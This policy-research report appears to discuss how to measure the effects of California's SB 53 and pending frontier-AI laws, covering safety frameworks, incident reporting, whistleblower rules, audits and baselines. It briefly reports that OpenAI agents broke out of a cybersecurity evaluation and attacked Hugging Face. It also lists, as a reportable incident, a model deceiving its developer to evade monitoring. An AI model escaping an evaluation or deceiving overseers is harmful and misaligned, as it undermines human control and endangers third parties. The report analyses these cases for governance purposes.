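| Publish a safety framework | All six assumed developers had one | Full texts, with dates |
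| Publish a report with each new model | Common, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card | The reports themselves |
| Follow the framework | Companies promised to, with no penalty | Very little |
| Tell the state about risks from internal use | No state channel for this | None |
| Report critical incidents to the state | No state channel for this | Yearly totals from 2027 |
| Protect staff who report catastrophic risks | General state law on reporting illegal conduct | Yearly totals from 2027 |

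The duties near the top of the table leave little room for a before-and-after change, partly because of politics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills on AI failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 was also weakened before it passed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Evaluators can study only the laws that pass, so they should expect leading companies to have already adopted many of the duties in them.

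### Counting published frameworks

The publication dates in Zhu's collection make this count easy:

| Date | Six developers assumed covered | All twelve developers in the collection | Rise among the six by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 0 | 0 | 6 developers (100 points) |
| End of May 2024 | 3 | 3 | 3 developers (50 points) |
| September 2025, before the signing | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 1, 2026 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
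| July 2026 | 6 | 12 | |

A before-and-after comparison can therefore attribute all, half or none of the frameworks to SB 53, depending on the baseline date. Leaving out xAI changes only the May 2024 row, where the rise becomes two out of five developers, or 40 percentage points.

The timing of the frameworks rules out the largest estimate of SB 53's effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and developers had no reason to expect SB 53 until after that veto, so SB 53 can't have caused those three. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs between February 3 and February 10, 2025, late enough for SB 53 to have played a part. The law can therefore account for at most three developers, or 50 points.

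The true figure is probably zero. All three companies were due to publish a framework by February 10 under the Seoul commitments. Four other developers in Zhu's collection, including Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, published their first frameworks in the same month, and a California bill is unlikely to explain all of them.

A comparison group seems to confirm this, but the result is fragile. The group consists of Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic, a small American developer, all assumed to be outside SB 53's coverage. Between the veto and July 2026, the number of developers with frameworks rose from three to six among the six covered developers and from two to four among these four. The share rose by 50 percentage points in both groups, so the difference-in-differences estimate is zero. But Zhu collected frameworks only from developers that had published one, so both groups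 were bound to finish at 100%. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had promised frameworks but not published them. Adding them to the comparison group changes its increase to 33 points, from two of six to four of six, and the estimate for SB 53 to 17 points. That estimate is equivalent to one covered developer and results entirely from the change in the comparison group.

The bounds formula isn't useful here because it starts from an estimate of zero. Going through the six developers one by one is more informative and gives an effect of zero to three, with zero most likely.

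The answer also depends on what counts as a framework. If the outcome is a document written to comply with SB 53, no developer had one in September 2025. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, and *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to release such a plan. This definition would attribute every document to the law, but only because nobody can write a compliance plan for a law that doesn't exist, so the count would just measure paperwork.

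### Incident reports

The baseline is much easier to set for reports of critical safety incidents. Before SB 53, California had no system for receiving them. The Office of Emergency Services now runs a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, as described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. No developer could have used the portal early, so there was no anticipatory effect on the number of reports. The baseline is zero whichever starting date the evaluator picks, and every report filed is an effect of the law.

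Unfortunately, the count may stay close to zero. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
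- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The third kind would exclude a model that escaped and did only financial damage. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident did not apply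 and that the fourth was doubtful. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead.

An evaluator who counted only reports to the state could therefore miss the best-known AI incident of the law's first year. The evaluator also could not conclude from a count of zero that developers were hiding anything.

The definition may also change. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If legislators broaden the definition, the number of reports will probably rise even if developers behave as before. A fair comparison between years would then require sorting the new reports by the old definition, which only the state could do.

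A more meaningful outcome would be the share of serious incidents that any government learns about within 15 days. Its baseline is less certain, though, because the European duty to report serious incidents began to apply in August 2025, and some developers may have told American agencies about incidents informally. The evaluator has to choose between a count that has an exact baseline but may be a poor measure of safety, and a better measure whose baseline is partly unknown.

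Little public data will be available in either case. The state's public records law does not apply to incident reports. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. With so few developers, a total of two or three incidents would not show whether many of them were reporting or one was unusually candid.

### Whistleblowers

Before SB 53, California already banned retaliation against employees who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of law, and the attorney general ran a hotline for such reports. Both belong in the baseline for whistleblower protection. SB 53 extends protection to reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. An evaluator can most plausibly treat this extension as new.

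SB 53's new whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger in another team's model may have only the older law to rely on. Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* how late amendments narrowed the protected group. The amendments also removed contractors, although FPF's *California's SB 53* still lists them as protected. The final text of the law is therefore the better source for counting protected workers.

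Developers could prepare for SB 53's requirement of an anonymous internal reporting channel in a way they couldn't for the reporting portal. Zhu's collection includes an Anthropic policy, dated December 4, 2025, on how staff report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It appeared four weeks before the requirement took effect, which looks like preparation. But the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic may have planned the reporting policy anyway. Earlier drafts would help settle whether the law prompted it.

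From 2027, the attorney general must also publish yearly totals of the reports received from protected employees. These totals will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that companies have become more dangerous or that employees feel safer speaking up, and there are no earlier totals for comparison. The attorney general could produce rough totals for earlier years by counting old hotline calls about AI developers.

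### Did the law change what the frameworks say?

Apart from the 30-day promise that follows SB 53's wording, most of Anthropic's compliance framework seems to restate commitments the company had made elsewhere.

The framework's list of changes is the best evidence. Anthropic revised the framework's risk tiers on March 2, 2026, six days after it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It revised the framework again in June and July, and both times it said that some of the changes followed updates to the voluntary policy. The July revision, for example, changed the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic seems to decide such questions in its voluntary policy, then copy the result into the compliance framework. The list doesn't show whether the thresholds became stricter or looser.

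Some of the additions probably come from Europe. In March, Anthropic introduced tiers for harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not. Anthropic says the framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements." An evaluator who credited California's law with everything in the document would be crediting it with some of the Code's effects.

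One commitment became easier to enforce but less specific. Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy described the security audits that Anthropic expected, including independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by expert attackers. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. The closest match Zhu found is in the compliance framework, which states only that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed." Anthropic could now face a penalty if it skipped the reviews, but it could satisfy the new sentence with much less than the old passage described. An evaluation should report strictness and enforceability separately, because this change would lower the score for strictness and raise the one for enforceability.

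Microsoft is the clearest case of regulation loosening a commitment. Its first framework promised a discussion every six months of how to improve the document. In February 2026 the company changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations." SB 53 and the European Code both require a yearly review, so the explanation is good evidence that regulation caused the change, but it doesn't identify which regulation. Legal minimums can lead a company that was doing more to do less, and an evaluator who looks only for added commitments will miss this.

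An evaluation would find that xAI's framework had become stronger if it ended in January 2026, but mostly weaker if it ended in July. The December 2025 version, which SB 53 probably influenced given the title and date, mostly strengthened or added commitments, while the June 2026 version mostly weakened or removed them. The December version required a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% on a test called MASK. The June version replaced this limit with general criteria for accepting "systemic risk," a European term.

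OpenAI issued a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026. Zhu treats it as a companion to the Preparedness Framework, and nobody has yet traced which of its commitments are new. Comparing the two frameworks would be worthwhile because the Preparedness Framework has not changed since its April 2025 version, which predates the law.

There are signs that regulation affected the text for three of the six developers, but some changes strengthened commitments while others weakened them, and only a few suggest the influence of California in particular. These changes can't be soundly turned into a percentage, because deciding whether one promise to publish a justification outweighs a less frequent review requires a judgment about safety.

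### Can a law have an effect if nothing changes?

If all six developers had a framework before SB 53 and still have one, the law seems to have achieved nothing on this point. The standard reply, which Anthropic gave when it released its compliance framework, is that making existing practices mandatory prevents companies from quietly abandoning them as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

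The reply is correct in principle, since companies might have backed away from the practice without the law. If two of the six would have withdrawn their frameworks by now, SB 53 made the number two higher than it would otherwise have been, even though the count stayed at six. The objection assumes that voluntary practice would have continued unchanged, which is as much a guess as assuming that it would have collapsed.

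But supporters still have to show that a decline was likely without the law, and a stable count can't show that. If, for illustration, each of the six developers would have had an independent 10% chance of withdrawing its framework in any year without the law, the expected effect of SB 53 after one year would be 0.6 developers. There would also be a 53% chance (0.9^6) that none of them withdrew that year even without the law. After five years, the expected effect would grow to about 2.5 developers, and the chance of no withdrawals without the law would fall to 4%. A stable count would then be good evidence against a 10% risk combined with an ineffective law, but it still wouldn't show whether the law had kept the frameworks in place or the risk had been low all along.

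The record from before 2026 doesn't settle the question either. By the time SB 53 applied, the six developers had kept frameworks in place for a combined total of almost nine years, and none is known to have withdrawn one. If each developer had a 10% chance per year of withdrawing its framework, there would still be a 40% chance that none did, so the yearly risk could easily have been 10%, or close to zero.

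Developers outside the law would provide better evidence. If they start to withdraw their frameworks while covered developers keep theirs, the case for locking in becomes much stronger. For now, someone should check whether G42 and Magic still publish their frameworks and, if not, when and why they stopped. Zhu obtained those two frameworks from the Internet Archive, but got the latest version of each of the six covered developers' frameworks from the company itself. This may mean only that some files moved.

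SB 53 lets companies weaken a framework if they justify the change publicly, so at most it can guarantee that they don't abandon commitments quietly. The few revisions that Zhu could compare show no improvement even on that.

The duty to report on each new model may be the best place to look for evidence that SB 53 prevented backsliding, because companies were already skipping such reports. An evaluator could list every major release by the six developers since 2023 and record whether the promised risk assessments came with it. If the share of releases with assessments was falling before 2026 and then recovered, and there was no similar recovery among developers the law doesn't cover, SB 53 would be a likely cause.

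The early signs are mixed. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, the law did not prevent this lapse, but it made a penalty possible. OpenAI could be fined, whereas xAI faced no Californian penalty over Grok 4 a year earlier.

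The effect of such a threat depends on someone noticing the breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The clearest public example of the law sustaining a practice would be a developer publishing missing assessments after a warning from the attorney general. Inside a company, the equivalent would be lawyers citing SB 53 to reject a proposal to skip a report or withdraw a framework. The attorney general could ask for records of such decisions in an investigation, but an outside evaluator would probably have to interview the people who made them.

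## Recording a baseline for laws not yet in force

Much of the uncertainty about SB 53 exists because nobody took measurements in time. For example, nobody counted outside tests before developers could expect the law, or asked compliance staff how likely they thought it was to pass. Evaluators can still do both for several laws that don't yet apply.

### Which laws may be coming

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

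The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, they introduced the core of that draft as a bill. Its duties depend on a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has so far not formally supported the revision.

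The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

None of these bills has a start date. Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027, and any that are reintroduced will get new numbers. An evaluator should therefore track each proposed duty, such as independent audits, rather than a bill number. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would give developers a long time to prepare. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, those measures would apply from January 2029.

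Britain has no dedicated AI bill. The government wants an international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But new powers could arrive through other legislation, which someone watching only for an "AI bill" would miss. In October 2026, ministers proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

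| Proposal or law | Status in early December 2026 | Possible dates | What to record first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | None set | Independent audits, incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Bill before the Senate | None set | Government reviews before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Mostly 18 months after enactment | Tests before internal use, human oversight of AI research |
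| British AI bill | No bill yet | Probably not before late 2027 | Access that companies already give government testers |
| EU high-risk duties | Law, with postponed duties | Dec 2, 2027 and Aug 2, 2028 | Risk management and human oversight in areas such as hiring |

A baseline for a federal law would already include the effects of state laws and current federal practice. Illinois has enacted a state law, as have California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already handles releases. An evaluator therefore needs to know which models the government has reviewed and whether it delayed any of them.

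Audits are the most urgent practice to record. The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to observe directly which companies already had such an auditor.

### Saving the documents

Published policies are the easiest part of the record to collect. For each framework, Zhu stored the original file, a plain-text copy, a note of its source and a SHA-256 hash, which is a string of 64 characters calculated from the file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash, so a later reader can check that the file is the one Zhu saved.

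Companies don't always announce when they change a document. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a file but kept the same address or version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name and date. Zhu also had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive, and could not retrieve three versions he knew had existed.

An evaluator could run a program that downloads each policy every day and compares its hash with the previous one. A new hash may mean only that someone fixed a typo, so a person still has to compare the texts. The hash also doesn't prove when a file was saved. The evaluator could deposit the hashes in a public archive that dates its entries, which would show that the files existed by that date, because nobody can calculate a file's hash before the file exists.

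The collection should go beyond safety frameworks. Zhu left out model cards, but for a law on testing they may be the best public evidence. For the EU's high-risk duties, the useful documents would include the instructions and contracts that software companies give to employers.

### Scoring practices the same way each time

Researchers can apply today's questions to saved documents years later, but they have to score some evidence while it is fresh. Wang and colleagues observe that companies often remove old documents from their websites or bury them several pages deep. The researchers' scoring method also relied partly on an AI search service, which may return different results next year. Anyone repeating the exercise should save every page that supports a score, along with the search terms and the date.

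The rubric should stay fixed between rounds, because a change in the scoring rules could be mistaken for a change in developers' conduct. This is hard because scorers find unclear cases only once they start. Zhu had to settle six questions about his coding rules after the first pass, and added a category for changes that a company had only partly announced. If a rubric has to change, the evaluator can rescore the old documents under the new rules and publish both sets of scores.

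If a language model does the scoring, its developer may retire it before the second round. It would be sensible to have people score a sample by hand in each round and to check the new model against their scores.

### Asking about practices that companies don't publish

Public documents leave out much of what an evaluator needs. They rarely establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes giving independent auditors access to internal records and staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and the public would get a summary.

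The proposal is for checking safety claims, but the same access could produce a baseline. The auditors hired under the Joint Commitment could record when each practice began and what it covered at the end of 2026. The European Commission can already request information from providers of general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the top two are not yet feasible, including the level where auditors could rule out serious deception. A confidential baseline taken now by either route would therefore depend partly on trusting the company.

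Where no auditor or regulator has access, a researcher could run a confidential survey twice a year. Questions about specific events ("Did anyone outside the company test your last three models before release?") are better than questions about how seriously the company takes safety. Companies may still refuse to answer, and those with weak safety practices have the strongest reason to.

A company that won't share its records could at least deposit their hashes. If it later claimed it had a security plan in December 2026, before a law was likely, it could produce the plan and anyone could check it against the hash. This would prove that the plan existed then, but not that anyone followed it. The company could also reveal only the documents that help its case.

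### Recording what developers expected

Records of conduct don't show when developers began to expect a law, and people's memories of this are unreliable once they know how the vote went. In mid-September 2026, a federal law looked distant. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president opposed to regulation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month. Less than three months later, Congress had three serious proposals. If one passes in 2027, people will be tempted to assume that everyone had expected it.

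Forecasting questions are the most direct measure of expectations. A forecasting site could ask every month how likely a federal law requiring independent audits is to pass by a certain date. It should also ask when the duty would start to apply. Suppose forecasters think there is a 40% chance that the SAFE AI Act will become law by the end of June 2027. With an 18-month delay, its main duties could not apply in 2027, but there would be at least a 40% chance that they apply by January 2029, if Congress doesn't change them. Malani and Reif's equation uses these expectations, which researchers usually have to guess. However, forecasters' expectations may differ from developers'. A company's lobbyists may know more than the public, and its engineers may not be following the bill at all.

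Listed companies describe their risks in annual reports, which sometimes mention pending laws. An early version of *Follow the Pipeline* found that companies expressed more concern about political risk when more of the pending proposals were relevant to them. But lawyers often write these passages to protect the company from lawsuits, and may mention a law that nobody expects to pass. Private companies may publish no such report. The same study found that small and financially constrained firms reacted especially strongly to proposed rules, so the companies with the least public reporting may be among those that change their behavior most before a law applies.

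Quarterly American lobbying filings list the bills a company lobbied on, so they are good evidence that the company knew about a bill. They don't show which side it took or how likely it thought the bill was to pass, and a company may lobby hardest against a bill it expects to defeat. Leaks sometimes provide some of this information. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The company evidently thought a federal law was possible enough to be worth drafting. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could have prevented stronger regulation later. If so, the draft may also show that Anthropic expected something stricter.

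Responses to government consultations are more detailed, and companies sometimes describe in them what they already do. But a company that wants a weaker rule may overstate what the rule would cost, or claim that the industry already follows good practice and needs no rule. Some responses never become public. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are asking experts for comments on their text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and someone should ask them to keep the comments they receive.

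If forecasts, filings and a confidential survey of compliance staff all shifted within the same few months, that would be fairly convincing evidence of when developers began to expect the law. Any one of these sources alone would not be enough.

### Reports on what a pledge changed

Pledges also need a baseline, since a later law may get the credit for what they achieved. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment. In it, they would list what they did for each promise and clarify whether they would have acted differently without it. For the Joint Commitment, six months ends on March 29, 2027.

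A list of actions alone would not show additionality, which is the part of a change that would not have happened without the pledge. Suppose a company ran 10 outside tests in the year before it signed and 20 in the year after. It could report an increase of 10, but if it had already approved a budget for 14, the pledge added at most 6.

To support a claim of additionality, a report would therefore need:

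- what the company was doing on the day it signed, from records made at the time;
- what it had already planned or budgeted for;
- when it decided on each change, and the document that records the decision;
- other reasons for the change, including laws, customers and accidents;
- anything it cut back to make room for the new work.

Someone outside the company should check the answers against its records. Even then, the earlier plan may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the pledge. Companies drop budgeted projects, and a company that expected the pledge may have added the extra tests to its plan for that reason. Six months is too short to carry out some promises, such as better protection for model weights, so a second report would be useful.

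### Writing the evaluation plan in advance

An evaluator with enough freedom to choose dates and explanations can make almost any result look like a success. If conduct doesn't change after the law applies, the law's supporters can say that developers prepared early. If conduct didn't change beforehand either, they can say that the law prevented a decline. Critics can attribute every early change to something else. The best protection is for the evaluator to publish a plan before seeing the results.

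Here is what a plan might contain for a federal duty to commission independent audits:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How many more developers have outsiders audit their models before release because of the law, including those that started early? |
| Main cut-off date | June 3, 2026, the day before the discussion draft appeared |
| Other cut-off dates | March 31, 2026; September 28, 2026; the day before the duty applies |
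| Outcomes | Share of major releases that outsiders audited first; what the auditors could examine |
| Anticipation window | From June 4, 2026, until the duty applies |
| Evidence that an early change was anticipation | A dated document that gives the bill as a reason, or a detail that only the bill requires |
| Comparison | Developers below the law's size threshold, and practices it doesn't cover |

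The March date is included in case developers expected a law before they saw a draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the American debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model that April, most visibly among Trump administration officials. The September date is the day before the Joint Commitment, which could lead to many of the same audits.

The plan should then state which results would count against the law. One such result would be that audits are no more common a year after the duty applies than at any of the cut-off dates, and no records show that a developer had considered stopping them. Another would be that audits spread just as quickly among developers the law doesn't cover. It would also count against the law if company records showed that nearly all the new audits resulted from the Joint Commitment, or if more models were audited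 but auditors could examine less than before. The evaluator should also decide in advance how large a change would be meaningful. With about ten developers, the threshold might be that the law accounts for a change in at least two of them.

If a plan has to change, for instance because Congress rewrites the duty, the evaluator can publish a new version that explains why and keep the old one available.

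The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems deserve a separate plan. They cover many more companies than a law on frontier models, so statistical methods that fail with ten developers are more likely to work. But companies have known about these duties since April 2021, so a survey in early 2027 would come nearly six years too late to measure their full effect. It could still help estimate the additional effect of the new deadline.

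### What the record will still lack

Frontier developers have had reason to expect regulation since at least 2023. CSIS describes a time when OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, the EU was rewriting its AI Act to cover them, and governments were gathering for a summit on AI safety. The American government later turned against state regulation of frontier AI, and interest in a federal law revived in 2026. Developers may have started some practices when concern first rose, dropped some of them when it faded, and kept others.

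A record that begins in December 2026 will reflect whatever remains of the state laws, the European duties and the companies' own promises. It can help show what a federal law adds to them, but not what developers would have done if nobody had ever threatened to regulate them, because no frontier developer has worked under those conditions for years. Older documents help only a little, because they mostly cover what companies chose to publish.

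Some of the missing evidence exists only in people's memories. Employees who worked on the first safety frameworks may remember whether anyone mentioned regulation when the company decided to publish. Researchers should interview them soon, before more of them change jobs and before another law passes and affects what they remember.
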